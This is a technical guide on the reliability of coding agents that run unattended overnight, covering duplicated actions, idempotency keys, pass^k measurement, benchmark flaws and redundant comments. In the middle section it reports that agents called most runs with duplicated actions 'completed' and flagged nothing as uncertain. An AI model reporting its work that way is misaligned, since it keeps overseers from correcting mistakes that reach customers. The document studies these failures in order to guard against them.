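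At the highest fault level, the share of runs with duplicated actions fell from 72% to 20% on the customer task and from 76% to 20% on the invoice task, while success on the customer task rose from 64% to 100%. At the lowest level, the share with duplicated actions fell from 20% to zero on the customer task and from 32% to zero on the invoice task. In a separate test at the medium level, a version that checked but never retried succeeded in about 80% of runs, compared with 72% for checking and retrying and 58% for the baseline, so most of the benefit seems to come from checking.

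The size of the improvement is harder to interpret. The baseline agent retried blindly because its instructions told it to, so the experiment can't show how often an agent would do this on its own. *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) provides much better evidence on that question, with 25,930 runs across nine models. The agents worked with six simulated services, including billing, email and software deployment, and a ledger recorded every action that took effect.

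When a service acted but its confirmation got lost, the six strongest models duplicated the action in only 0.5% of runs. They nearly always checked what had happened before trying again. Two weaker models duplicated the action in 18% of runs. In UndoBench, another benchmark that Wang and colleagues cite, retrying without checking first duplicated the action in 53% of trials after a lost confirmation.

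The strong models did badly when checking could not settle the question. In 56% of runs where the request was still on its way when the agent checked, the agent found nothing, sent the request again, and duplicated the action once the original arrived. When the network delivered a single request twice, the action was duplicated in 74% of runs, and the agent never saw an error. Three commercial harnesses produced almost the same results as a minimal one, so changing the harness is unlikely to help.

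Li proves that no agent can solve the delayed-request problem by checking alone unless it knows how long a request can take. Suppose an agent always finishes the job within ten minutes when its original request is lost. It must then resend the request within that time. If the original is only delayed and arrives after an hour, the agent can't tell the two cases apart during the first ten minutes, so it resends the request and the action happens twice.

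Waiting helps only if the delay has a short, known limit. When every delayed request arrived after 90 seconds, waiting two minutes before checking produced exactly one action in 99% of runs. When delays ranged from 40 seconds to two hours, waiting an hour did so in only 84% of runs, and the average run took about 50 minutes.

Someone who reads the agent's report in the morning will probably not learn about the duplicates. In 90% of the runs with a duplicated action, the agent reported the task as completed, and in 80% it also listed nothing as uncertain. Asking the agent in the brief to perform every action exactly once helps a little. All the tasks ended with this request, and when Li removed it, duplicates rose from 12% to 22% in cases that a check could settle, and from 58% to 71% for delayed requests.

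### How to prevent and catch wrong calls

The following measures are in the order in which they affect a call, from the choice of tool to the handling of repeated failures.

**Agents should have few, distinct tools.** An agent can't misuse a tool it doesn't have, so the invoice job should have tools to search, read, edit and run tests, but not to send email. Overlapping tools make a wrong choice more likely, so one way to edit a file is better than three. Names should make consequential differences obvious, as "preview_email" and "send_email" do. The evidence for this advice is thinner than for the rest, and the case for it is mainly common sense. Toolathlon tasks came with 70 tools on average, many of them irrelevant, and Li and colleagues expect unrelated tools to make a task harder.

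**The harness should check arguments strictly** and reject any request with a missing field, an unknown option or a path outside the folders named in the brief. If it refuses any edit outside "billing", the mistake with the "legacy" folder becomes a visible error that takes two steps to fix. In Narasimhan's experiment, the two larger models returned the right result in 30% and 43% of trials when they wrote queries freely, and in 55% and 58% when they filled in a strict form. The two smaller models gained only three to five points, because they failed to produce a valid query in 35% and 47% of trials. For an unattended run, a rejected request is still better than a wrong result that looks right. Strict checks don't catch every error, since the larger models always filled in the form validly but still got the wrong result in more than 40% of trials.

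**Error messages should show the model what to do next.** The model has to guess after "Invalid path", but it can correct the call in one step if the message is "No file called export.py in billing. The folder contains invoice_export.py and tax_export.py". The agent that misread "sudo: not found" might have done better with "sudo is not installed. You already have administrator rights, so run the command without it."

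A message should also make clear whether the action took place. In Li's experiment, the strongest models duplicated an action in 0.5% of runs after a timeout but in 8% after a server error, although the service had carried out the request in both cases. For the two weaker models, the figures were 18% and 47%. A tool that can't tell what happened should therefore report "outcome unknown" instead of "failed".

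Success messages need the same care. The agent that built its website in the wrong place could have noticed the mistake at step 2 if the harness had shown the current folder after every command. A test command that finds no tests should report an error.

**After a write, the harness or the agent should read the state back** and compare it with what the agent intended. Confirming that a record exists isn't enough, because a half-completed call can create an invoice without an amount. The check can return "done", "not done" or "unknown", and only "not done" justifies another attempt.

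Checking a write takes one extra step. If a silent error wastes 150 steps, checking every write saves steps only if more than one write in 150 is silently wrong. An agent that gets 99.5% of its steps right makes one error in 200, and only some of those errors are silent. It therefore makes sense to check the writes that later steps depend on and any that affect customers, but not every small edit.

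The check also needs up-to-date data. After a lost confirmation, agents that checked before resending still duplicated the action in 13.4% of runs if the service was slow to show changes, compared with 0.8% if it showed them immediately. A check can also give false reassurance. Li tested a protective layer with a notice that it would verify any action before repeating it. With this layer, GPT-6 Sol asked the human operator for help less often, and its duplicate rate after delayed requests rose from 50% to 71%.

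**Every request that changes something should carry an identifier, called an idempotency key.** The service stores the identifier with the result. If another request arrives with the same identifier, the service returns the stored result without acting again, so it no longer matters whether the original request was lost, slow or delivered twice. When Li made every service accept identifiers, agents used them in 98% of runs without further help, and duplicates fell from 28% to 4%.

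An agent can defeat this protection by rewriting its request. An ordinary program resends a saved copy of the request, but a language model writes it anew each time. The model may invent a new identifier, for example by adding "-retry1" to the old one. Some systems calculate the identifier from the content of the request, so a small change such as "Dear Mr O'Brien" instead of "Hello Mr O'Brien" produces a different one. The service then treats the second request as new and sends a second email. Wang and colleagues point out that this can also happen when an agent resumes from a saved state and reconstructs a request it has already sent.

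In Li's data on delayed requests, none of the 432 retries with the original identifier caused a duplicate. Both retries with a new identifier did, as did 68% of the 56 retries where the first attempt had no identifier. Omitting the identifier was thus much more common than changing it. The harness can prevent both problems by creating one identifier for each intended action, such as "corrected invoice for order 1042", storing it outside the context window and attaching it to every attempt, whatever the model writes. It should also resend the saved request rather than a new version, because some services reject a known identifier with different content.

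Many services don't accept identifiers. In the original version of Li's simulation, only two of the eleven kinds of action that needed an identifier accepted one, and Li suspects that many real services are worse. If such a service also has no reliable way to look up what happened, the safest option for an overnight run is to record the action as uncertain and leave it for a person.

Many software libraries automatically repeat a failed request before the model sees an error. This is harmless when the request only reads data but dangerous when it changes data. In Li's runs, the share in which every action happened exactly once fell from 72% to 50% with up to three automatic retries. Automatic retries should be off for any action that isn't safe to repeat.

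The harness should also count the model's repeated calls. After, say, three identical calls with the same result, it can refuse a fourth and tell the model to try another approach or record the problem and move on to other work. This won't stop an agent that keeps making slightly different repairs to the wrong thing, for which a limit on the total steps in a repair is more useful. Successful recoveries took a median of five steps, so after twelve there is good reason to make the agent re-examine its diagnosis before it changes anything else.

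## Measuring how reliably a model uses tools

Before leaving an agent to run overnight, an operator needs to know whether that particular combination of model, harness and tools will work correctly throughout the run. Published results usually give an average success rate, which doesn't show this.

Two agents with the same 90% success rate on a team's ten nightly jobs can need different amounts of checking. If one agent always fails at the same job and only that job, the team can give that job to a person and trust the agent with the rest. If the other has an independent 10% chance of failing at each job, somebody has to check all ten results every morning, because all ten succeed on only 35% of nights.

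### Three levels of measurement

A tester can look at a single call, at a whole task, or at the same task repeated several times.

Each call can be judged by whether the agent picked the right tool and arguments at that point in the run. This shows where a run went wrong, such as when the agent opened the file in "legacy", but not whether the agent finished the job, since it can recover from a bad call.

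Most benchmarks score whole tasks, where only the end state counts, such as whether Mr O'Brien can download his invoice. A single success could be luck. Repeating the task shows how much luck was involved, but it costs several times as much.

### pass^k and pass@k

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) introduced pass^k, the chance that an agent succeeds in all of k attempts at a task, averaged over tasks. The older measure, pass@k, is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. In the benchmark, the agent handles customer service for a shop or an airline, and a second language model plays the customer. Software then compares the final database with the one correct result.

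Pass^8 and pass@8 can differ greatly for the same agent. If each attempt has an independent 90% chance of success, the chance that all eight attempts succeed (pass^8) is 0.9^8, or about 43%. The chance that at least one succeeds (pass@8) is 1 − 0.1^8, or almost exactly 100%. If the agent runs a job every night for 30 nights, the chance that every run succeeds is about 4%.

If a reliable check can pick out the good attempt and failed attempts do no harm, pass@k is the relevant metric. Otherwise every attempt has to be right, so the relevant metric is pass^k.

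To estimate pass^k for a task, a tester runs it n times, counts the c successes, and calculates the share of all possible groups of k runs that contain only successes. This share is C(c, k) / C(n, k), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. With nine successes in ten runs, there are 45 possible groups of eight, and nine of them exclude the failed run, so the estimate is 20%. This differs from the 43% above because ten runs are too few to estimate pass^k precisely for a single task. The estimate would be 100% with no failures, 20% with one and 2% with two, and over many tasks that each have a true success rate of 90%, the estimates average 43%.

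An average success rate isn't enough to calculate pass^k. In the first τ-bench results, GPT-4o solved about 61% of shop tasks per attempt and had a pass^8 of about 25%. If every task had been equally difficult, pass^8 would have been 2%, so GPT-4o must have solved some tasks nearly every time and others rarely. Choosing a model by its average can also mean choosing the less consistent one. *CAST* (Saeidi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports results for small models trained for the same shop tasks. One version succeeded in 28.3% of single attempts and had a pass^4 of 9.6%, while the figures for another were 26.1% and 16.5%.

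### Has reliability improved along with ability?

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on τ-bench and GAIA, a set of general assistant tasks such as web research. It ran every task five times. Its twelve metrics cover four properties: whether results repeat (consistency), whether they hold when conditions change (robustness), whether the agent can detect its own failures (predictability), and how much harm failures cause (safety).

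One consistency score, meant to separate reliability from ability, is (2p − 1)^2, where p is the agent's success rate on a given task. The score is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, 0.64 at a 90% success rate, and 0 at 50%. Because an agent that fails every time gets a perfect score, the score is meaningful only alongside the success rate.

Over those two years, overall reliability improved only a little, with moderate gains on τ-bench and almost none on GAIA. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, possibly because a larger model can approach a problem in more ways and doesn't always choose the same one. Rewording the instructions without changing their meaning also affected some models' results considerably.

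The findings on confidence are the most relevant to someone who reads results in the morning. Recent models had become better calibrated, so when they stated 80% confidence, they succeeded closer to 80% of the time. But on GAIA they had not become noticeably better at giving their failures lower confidence than their successes, and some of the newest had become worse. A developer therefore can't rely on finding the failures by reading only the results for which the agent stated low confidence.

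The study used one harness per benchmark, and the newest models it tested, such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, already have successors. Its figures are therefore a weak guide to what a buyer would get today. The gap between ability and consistency is still a good reason to measure both.

### Scoring single calls

When a run fails at its sixth call, that call may have been hard, or an earlier mistake may have made it impossible to get right. *Invocation-Level Reliability of Tool-Using Agents* (Noorain, Mohanty et al., 2026) separated these causes by scoring calls both when the model was given a correct history up to that point and when it worked from its own earlier calls. The tasks were chains of up to eight calls. Each tool returned a number, and whether that number was odd or even determined which tool to use next.

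On six-call chains, Llama 3.1 8B got 57% of calls right with a correct history and 18% with its own history. Its earlier mistakes thus reduced its accuracy by a relative 69%. For Allam 2 7B, another small model, the reduction was 68%. Accuracy also fell on longer chains when the history was correct, but much less.

Larger models did far better. Llama 3.3 70B lost 19% on six-call chains, and Qwen3.6 27B made no errors in 298 calls, so the 70% figure doesn't describe a current coding agent. The method could still be useful for one, provided the test chains are long enough. On four-call chains, nearly all of Llama 3.3 70B's mistakes came on the last call, so there were no later calls for them to affect and the model seemed unaffected by its own mistakes.

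Noorain and colleagues also wanted to estimate how much an earlier mistake lowers the accuracy of later calls (severity) and how often a model gets back on track (recovery), but they found that their scoring rule determined both results in advance. The rule compared each call with a single list of correct calls. After using the wrong tool, a model had a number that wasn't on the list, and it couldn't work out the right one because the formulas inside the tools were hidden. None of the 869 calls made after a mistake matched the list, and for the 580 of them that were followed by another call, that next call never matched either. A model that corrected a fifth of its mistakes would have produced the same data as one that corrected none.

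Under this rule, severity is exactly 1 and recovery is 0 whatever the model does. But a standard statistical fit estimated severities of 0.92 and 0.73, and all the usual diagnostics showed no problems. Anyone who saw only the fit would have thought these estimates described the models' behavior.

The remedy is to judge whether each call is correct given the number the model actually has. Noorain and colleagues rescored their stored outputs this way. Under this rule, calls after a mistake were 15% less likely to be correct for Llama and 32% less likely for Allam, though the margins of error are wide. But an agent can follow every instruction perfectly from a wrong starting number and still fail the task, so call scores should be reported with a task score.

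Testing a coding agent by comparing it, call by call, with a recorded good run has the same problem. An agent that opens "legacy", notices its mistake and then fixes the right file no longer matches the recording, even though the customer gets his invoice.

### Testing with unreliable tools

Most benchmarks give agents tools that always work. Tian, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Function Calling*, built 1,106 tasks with working tools and then introduced one of five kinds of fault into each:

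- The tool no longer matches its documentation, for example because a field has a new name.
- Something between the agent and the tool drops or changes part of the request.
- The tool times out or crashes.
- The result arrives in an unexpected format.
- Two sources disagree or are incomplete.

Every task remained solvable, whether by retrying, switching tools or checking one source against another. Even so, none of the twelve models solved more than 51.3%. Most did worse on tasks that needed more tools:

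| Model | Up to 3 tools (104 tasks) | 4 tools (829 tasks) | 5 or more tools (173 tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubao Seed 2.0 Lite | 57.7% | 51.5% | 46.2% |
| GLM-5.1 | 49.0% | 42.8% | 33.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 44.2% | 46.1% | 42.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 44.2% | 41.4% | 37.6% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 26.9% | 20.3% | 22.0% |

The first column covers only 104 tasks, so its figures are uncertain by up to ten percentage points either way. The decline for GLM-5.1 is probably real, but the differences for GPT-5.4 could easily be due to chance.

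The number of calls did not explain which models recovered. Across the twelve models, it correlated only weakly with accuracy (0.33, which could be chance with twelve data points). After a first failed call, both strong and weak models most often retried the same tool.

In a further experiment with five models on 200 of the tasks, when a model failed, the researchers either gave it ten more rounds or told it what was wrong with the tools. The extra rounds raised accuracy by 3.5 to 11.5 percentage points, and the hint raised it by 25.5 to 35.5. GPT-5.4 Mini, for instance, reached 52% with more rounds and 84% with the hint. The models could usually work around a fault once they were told what it was. This is a strong argument for tools that report what went wrong, and against giving a stuck agent more rounds.

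Models did much better in tests by Rabanser and colleagues. When tools failed with a probability of 20%, most models kept nearly all of their accuracy. This is most likely because the faults were milder. They were mainly technical failures, such as API and authentication errors, whereas Tian and colleagues put a fault in every task and included misleading results. Rabanser and colleagues caution that they covered only some of the changes agents meet in practice. A team that tests its agent only with timeouts will probably overestimate its reliability.

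### Models that avoid their tools

A model can also avoid tool-use errors by rarely using tools. *TOOLMATH* (Choi, Lee et al., 2026) turned the steps of worked mathematics problems into about 12,000 small tools and gave models the tools each problem needed. GPT-5 answered 99.2% of the problems correctly but called a tool in only 3.9% of them. Its answer was correct every time it called one. Claude 4.6 answered 98.4% correctly and used tools in 65.6% of problems.

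The two models are equally accurate overall. GPT-5 is perfectly accurate when it uses tools, but it chose to use them on only a few problems. Neither figure measures how it would perform in a long chain of unavoidable tool calls. Choi and colleagues therefore report three figures together: how often the model calls a tool, how accurate it is when it does, and how accurate it is when it doesn't.

A model that does a sum without a calculator may still get it right, but an engineering agent can't know what is in a file it hasn't opened or whether a test it hasn't run would pass. Scale, a company that sells training data and evaluations, designed its MCP-Atlas benchmark so that no task can be solved from memory. The most common pattern among failed tasks was that the model called no tools at all, which accounted for 36% of failures on average. Anyone testing their own setup should likewise use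 tasks that require tools and check the log to confirm that the agent used them.

### Current benchmarks and their limits

A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so close to the maximum that their scores no longer show which is better. The best scores listed in late 2026 come from Scale's leaderboard and from the testing company Artificial Analysis, which published them on its *τ²-Bench Telecom Benchmark*, *τ³-Banking Benchmark*, *Terminal-Bench 2.1* and *Terminal-Bench 4.0 Benchmark* pages and in its announcement of AutomationBench-AA.

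| Benchmark | What the agent does | Best score | Saturated? |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench telecom | Solves phone problems together with a simulated customer | 99.1% | Yes |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 89 command-line tasks | 91.4% | Nearly |
| MCP-Atlas | 1,000 tasks with 220 tools from real services | 88.1% | Not quite |
| AutomationBench-AA | 657 office workflows across several applications | 68.5%, with partial credit | No |
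| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 66 harder command-line tasks | 67.2% | No |
| τ³-banking | Bank support that relies on a large document collection | 51.3% | No |

The AutomationBench-AA score dates from the benchmark's introduction, and newer models may have passed it. GPT-6 Astra earned 68.5% with partial credit but completed only 41.6% of workflows in full without breaking a rule. The lower figure is the relevant one for an unattended run.

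The original τ-bench tasks for airlines and shops are closer to saturation than their scores suggest, because some of them are broken. *J-tau* (Yano, Hirako and colleagues, 2026) found that about 10% had no reliable correct answer. One kind of broken task doesn't specify which of several payment cards to use, so the agent has to guess. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 87.3% on the English airline tasks overall, but 95.1% on the sound ones and 27.8% on those that needed repair.

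Yano and colleagues also found a flaw in the scoring. When a model returned nothing, or a tool call too malformed to read, the official software treated this as a technical fault, retried up to three times, and then left the attempt out of the average. Qwen3.5-4B, a very small model, scored 93.3% on airline tasks this way. Counting those attempts as failures lowered its score to 28.7%. Strong models' scores changed little, but the official scoring left out failures that a buyer would want to know about.

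The harness also affects scores. Terminal-Bench lists GPT-5.5 at 83.4% in OpenAI's Codex and 78.2% in the benchmark's own harness, Terminus 2. In April 2026, Scale upgraded the model that grades MCP-Atlas answers, added retries for temporary tool errors and changed the limit on tool use. With these changes, Claude Opus 4.5's score rose from 62.3% to 69.8%.

Leaderboards are good enough for drawing up a shortlist, but they rarely show how consistently a model performs. Artificial Analysis, for example, runs each Terminal-Bench 4.0 task three times but reports only the average. No leaderboard tests the buyer's own tools.

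### Testing one's own setup

A team can answer the buyer's question directly with the following procedure.

The best test tasks come from replaying finished work, such as bugs the team has already fixed. For each task, the tester restores the project to its state before the fix, gives the agent the original request as a proper brief, and checks the end result automatically. The restored copy's version history must not contain the fix, or the agent may find it. Outside services need stand-ins, so that a test run can't email real customers, and the stand-ins should record every action. Everything else should match the real setup, including the model version, harness, tools and permissions.

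**2. Run each task at least five times.** Say a team runs 40 tasks five times each. The agent succeeds every time on 28 tasks, three times out of five on eight, and never on four:

| Measure | Result | How it comes about |
|---|---|---|
| Average success rate | 82% | 164 of 200 runs |
| pass^5 | 70% | 28 of 40 tasks succeeded every time |
| pass@5 | 90% | 36 of 40 tasks succeeded at least once |

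The four tasks that failed every time may share a simple cause, such as a missing tool or permission. The eight with mixed results are suitable for unattended work only if a reliable check can catch the failures. Some caution is warranted even for the 28 tasks that passed every time, because an agent that fails a task 45% of the time still has a 5% chance of passing it five times in a row.

**3. Count silent errors separately.** The harness can count visible errors from its log, but the tester has to look for silent ones. The tester compares the final files and data with the expected ones, checks the stand-ins' records for duplicated or unrequested actions, and reads a random sample of calls that appeared to succeed. It also helps to record whether the agent later discovered and repaired each silent error.

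**4. Inject faults.** The tester repeats some of the tasks with one deliberate fault at a time, always leaving the agent a way to succeed:

| Injected fault | A good response |
|---|---|
| The search tool times out on one call in five | Retry, or search another way |
| The test command runs no tests and reports no failures | Notice that the number of tests is zero |
| A read returns an old version of a file | Notice that it conflicts with other evidence, and read it again |
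| The email service sends a message but returns a timeout | Check the outbox before resending |
| A field called "customer" becomes "client" | Work out the change and carry on |

For each fault, the tester records whether the agent noticed it, whether the task still succeeded, and whether the final report mentioned the problem. The tester also needs to run the same tasks repeatedly without faults to distinguish damage caused by the fault from the agent's ordinary variation.

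**5. Rewording the request.** Testing a few paraphrases of each request shows whether success depends on the exact wording. Translating the request is a harsher test. On shop tasks that needed no repair, Yano and colleagues found that Kimi K3 scored 84% in English and 48% in Japanese. At least part of the drop came from one formatting instruction in the prompt, which led the model to send customers raw data instead of sentences.

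### How many runs are enough

If an agent's true failure rate is p, the chance of n runs without a failure is (1 − p)^n. This falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. After n clean runs, a tester can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n.

| Runs without a failure | Failure rate could still be up to |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 10% |
| 60 | 5% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

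Showing a failure rate under 1% takes about 300 runs without a failure. If one of them fails, the upper limit on the failure rate rises to about 1.6%, and the tester needs about 470 runs in total, with no further failures, to bring it back under 1%. The invoice brief allows up to $20 in model fees per run, so 300 runs would cost up to $6,000. A team could afford that for a job that runs every night but would find it hard to justify for a job that runs once.

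The rule assumes that the test runs resemble the real work. If an agent attempts 60 tasks five times each and all 300 runs succeed, its average failure rate on those tasks is below about 1%. But future work will involve new tasks, and the test sampled only 60, so the upper limit on the share of new tasks that the agent can't do at all is 5%.

Testing single calls in isolation takes about as many calls as testing full runs. For a 200-call job to fail less than 1% of the time, fewer than about one call in 20,000 can make the job fail. Showing this takes about 60,000 calls without such a failure, the same number as in 300 full runs.

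### After a model or harness change

Changing the model, the harness, the tools or the standing instructions can alter how an agent uses its tools, so earlier results no longer count as evidence for the new setup. The team should rerun the same tasks before the next unattended night, and change only one thing at a time if it wants to know what caused a difference. It should also rerun them every few months even if it has changed nothing, because outside services change too. Rabanser and colleagues recommend these periodic reruns for the same reason.

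Small test sets will miss moderate declines. A team needs about 430 runs of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in success rate from 95% to 90%. Comparing the versions task by task requires fewer runs. Suppose both versions attempt the same 50 tasks once, and the new version fails ten tasks that the old one passed but passes two that the old one failed. If the versions were equally good, a split at least this uneven would happen only about 4% of the time, so the new version is probably worse.

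Silent errors are too rare for this kind of comparison. If the new version sends even one duplicate email in testing, someone should read that trajectory before the agent gets access to real customers, regardless of the totals.

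## What redundant comments cost and how to keep them out

A comment is a note in source code that the computer ignores when it runs the program. A redundant comment repeats the code or records the latest change to it, without giving a reason. This version of the invoice fix has two redundant comments and one worth keeping:

```python
# Build the file name from the customer's name
filename = customer.name + ".pdf"

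# Updated: now removes apostrophes
filename = filename.replace("'", "")

# Pass customer.name here, not filename, because the
# printed invoice must keep the apostrophe
print_invoice(customer.name, filename)
```

"Build the file name" restates the line below it. "Updated" describes an edit that the version history already records, and it means little to anyone who never saw the old code. The last comment gives the reason for a choice, which the code doesn't show. Without it, someone tidying up might use the file name in both places and misspell Mr O'Brien's name on his invoice.

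In an unattended run, the next reader of a comment is usually another agent session, which has only the information in the files and is likely to treat the comment as evidence. Suppose the agent that edited the wrong copy of the invoice code had also written "Creates the invoices that customers download" at the top of that file. The next session searches for invoice downloads, finds the comment and edits the same unused file. The first agent's unnoticed mistake, which should have affected only one session, now misleads every session that reads the file.

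### Four costs

Redundant comments increase model fees, use space in the context window and take reviewers' time. They can also cause errors once they no longer match the code.

Suppose a large overnight job leaves 2,000 redundant comment lines of 12 tokens each, or 24,000 tokens in total. The provider charges $25 per million tokens the model writes and $5 per million it reads, with a 90% discount for reading cached text (text the provider has recently processed and stored).

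| | Tokens | Fee |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the comments once | 24,000 | $0.60 |
| Reading them 50 times | 1.2 million | $6.00 |
| Reading them 50 times with caching | 1.2 million | $0.60 |

The number of readings can be much higher, because each step counts as a reading. If all 2,000 lines stayed in the context window for 400 steps, reading them would cost $48, or $4.80 with caching. But an agent rarely has that many files open at once, and the fees alone would hardly justify much effort to remove the comments.

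The same 24,000 tokens would fill 12% of a 200,000-token context window, so the harness would have to shorten the history sooner.

A reviewer who spends three seconds on each of the 2,000 comments needs 100 minutes, which costs far more than $6 in wages. Skipping the comments saves that time, but the reviewer then misses the few that matter.

Comments become false when someone changes the code without updating them. If a later session changes the code to replace apostrophes with hyphens, the comment "now removes apostrophes" is wrong, but no test fails because tests don't check comments. Redundant comments are especially prone to this because they describe details that change often, while comments that explain a reason usually stay true for longer. This is probably the most serious of the four problems because one false comment can mislead an agent for a whole session, but how serious it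 is depends on how much models rely on comments.

### How much models rely on comments

How much a model comments is a poor guide to how well it programs. *Talking to Itself While Coding* (Pan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) examined the output of 88 models on LiveCodeBench, a set of competition-style programming problems. Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenReasoning-Nemotron-32B both solved about 81% of the problems, yet comments made up 71.4% of Gemini's output and 0.1% of Nemotron's. The content of the comments didn't clearly matter either. In a group of 13 models, those that gave reasons more often tended to score higher, but the link could have been chance once the researchers allowed for the number of comparisons they had made.

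To find out whether models act on comments, the researchers planted some. Three stronger models, including Claude Opus 4.7, solved each problem and began their solutions with 5 to 15 comment lines explaining the approach. The researchers kept only these comments, placed them at the start of a smaller model's answer as if it had written them, and let it continue. They did this with four small models, none with more than about nine billion parameters. The results below cover the problems that the stronger model had solved:

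| Content of the planted comments | Average change in success rate |
|---|---|
| A correct solution | +17.2 points |
| A correct solution with its lines shuffled | +11.7 points |
| Random text | −17.9 points |
| A solution to a different problem | −20.8 points |

Comments about a different problem did more harm than random text, so the small models were apparently following the comments and not just getting distracted. In another test that supports this, a language model altered one key step in the correct comments and left most lines unchanged. That one change cancelled the comments' benefit. Qwen3-8B solved 54% of the problems without planted comments, 71% with the correct ones and 48% with the altered ones. The other three models fell back to roughly their original success rates.

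Comments taken from failed solutions made no measurable difference, but this result is hard to interpret because those problems were so difficult that the small models almost never solved them anyway.

It isn't clear how far these findings apply to a long engineering run. The planted comments described a complete solution, and the model read them immediately before it wrote the code. A redundant comment is usually a line or two in one of many files, and it is often true. The main tasks were also short and needed no tools. The researchers repeated the experiment on 191 tasks in real C# and Java projects, with similar results. In 75 Java cases, the model succeeded with the right comments but failed with comments from another task, while the reverse happened in nine. But these tests used the same four small models, each with one attempt per task. A current coding agent can open other files and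 run tests, so it has more chances to detect a false comment, though how often it would do so is unknown.

Agents are most likely to write false comments when they describe their own faulty code. *On the Impact of Code Comments for Automated Bug-Fixing* (Vitale, Scalabrino and Guglielmi, 2026) tested how such comments affect bug fixing on 11,637 Java methods, each with a known bug and fix. GPT-3.5 wrote five one-sentence comments for each method, covering what it does, why it exists, how it works, how to use it and which conditions it guarantees. A small model trained on comments of this kind reproduced the exact fix for 9.8% of the methods when the comments were written from the corrected code, 2.7% when they were written from the buggy code, and 2.8% when it saw no comments.

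The gain to 9.8% overstates what comments can do in practice, because a comment written from the corrected code partly reveals the fix. The result for comments written from buggy code is closer to an unattended run, where an agent that introduces a bug and then describes its work will document the bug as intended behaviour. The drop from 2.8% to 2.7% is tiny, so the study is better evidence that such comments don't help than that they do harm. The two models in the main experiment were also very small, and Vitale and colleagues tested the much larger GPT-4.1 only with comments written from the corrected code.

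Comments did cause harm in some cases. In one, a method's comment read "catches any exceptions to set in the event", and the model's repair stored the wrong thing in the event. When the researchers deleted that phrase, the model produced the right fix. The comment came from the corrected code, so even an accurate comment can mislead if its wording is loose.

### Why a ban on comments can backfire

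The simplest policy would be to forbid comments. Pan and colleagues tested this and several other instructions on 14 models, this time without planted comments. In the table, a clear change is one that remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

| Instruction | Models that clearly improved | Models that clearly got worse |
|---|---|---|
| Write no comments | 0 | 4 |
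| At most one short comment per block of code | 0 | 3 |
| Follow Google's style guide for Python comments | 0 | 3 |
| Explain what the code does | 2 | 3 |
| Explain why you made each choice | 4 | 2 |

The ban cut the success rate of Gemma-4-E4B from 54% to 39% and that of GPT-5.4 Nano from 60% to 46%. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and DeepSeek-V3.2 each lost six or seven points. None of the gains in other models was significant, although the paper concludes that suppressing comments helps them. The largest gain was for GPT-OSS-120B, from 69% to 73%.

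The three models with the biggest losses normally use 39% to 59% of their output for comments. They may have been working out the solution in those comments, which the ban would have prevented. A thinking model reasons before it writes code, so it might lose less, but the experiment didn't isolate this effect.

Asking for reasons worked best of the five instructions, but it still made two models worse. For an unattended run, it seems safer to let the agent comment fairly freely while it works and remove the redundant comments once the tests pass. None of these studies tested this approach, but it keeps any benefit the model gets from its comments while writing and leaves clean files for the next session.

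### How much surplus agents produce

Coding agents differ widely in how much they comment. Kraishan's *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) found that in pull requests up to July 2025, the median share of comment lines in added code was 7.6% for Claude Code and zero for both Codex and human developers. But a high share doesn't prove that the comments are redundant.

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a paper arguing that research on coding agents neglects the people who use them, compared agents' bug fixes with the human fixes for the same bugs. They included only fixes that passed the tests, and ignored new files, test files and anything not written in Python, so leftover scripts could not inflate the results. For every model, more than 15% of the fixes were over one and a half times as long as the human version. Newer models tended to write longer fixes, and models that solved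 more bugs did not write noticeably shorter ones. Two language models then labelled the causes of the extra length, and a fix could have more than one:

| Cause | Share of overlong fixes |
|---|---|
| Wordy code | About 60% |
| Changes beyond the request | 50–65% |
| Unneeded error handling | 20–30% |
| Excessive comments and documentation | 20–30% |
| Unneeded abstractions | About 10% |

Labellers were told to treat the human fix as ideal, so they would have counted even a useful comment as excessive if the human developer hadn't written it. Even with that bias, comments were a less common cause of extra length than surplus code, so a comment policy alone would leave most of the extra length in place.

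Redundant code builds up when agents keep extending their own work. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) gave 15 models 36 programming problems, divided into 196 stages. At each stage, a new session received new requirements and the code from the previous stage, but none of the earlier conversation. This resembles a series of unattended sessions with no progress file. The benchmark defines verbosity as the share of lines that duplicate other code or match one of 137 wasteful patterns, such as a variable used only once. Because this measures redundant code, the results can't show whether comments build up in the same way.

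Verbosity rose in 75.5% of the runs. It averaged 44% in the agents' code, compared with 19% in 473 open-source Python projects. Those projects are a rough comparison, since many are mature and had several contributors. Nearly all the growth came from duplication. In one problem, Claude Opus 4.7 expanded the program's main function from 38 lines to 240 over eight stages. By the end, the function handled each of seven options in two almost identical blocks, although one shared helper could have handled them all.

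The researchers also told three models to avoid a list of wordy and over-engineered patterns:

| Model | Verbosity, plain instructions | Verbosity, with the list | Stages fully passed, plain instructions | Stages fully passed, with the list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 46% | 31% | 11.2% | 11.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 33% | 24% | 10.7% | 9.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 32% | 21% | 14.8% | 9.2% |

With the list, the models started with cleaner code, but the growth from stage to stage generally didn't slow. The exception was GPT-5.4, whose code improved over the course of the problems. The list also raised the cost per stage by 11% to 25%. For GPT-5.5, the number of stages fully passed fell from 29 to 18. Some of that drop could be chance, but no model passed more stages with the list than without it.

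Surplus code did little harm to later stages. The share of duplicated code hardly correlated with whether an agent passed the next stage (−0.04) and only weakly with what that stage cost (0.11). The total length of the program predicted cost much better (0.50), though this may partly reflect harder requirements at later stages. Each problem had at most eight stages, so the benchmark can't rule out greater harm over months of work. The newest models Orlanski and colleagues tested were GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7. A customer had complained about the "comment-verbosity" of Opus 4.7.

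### Instruction files that keep growing

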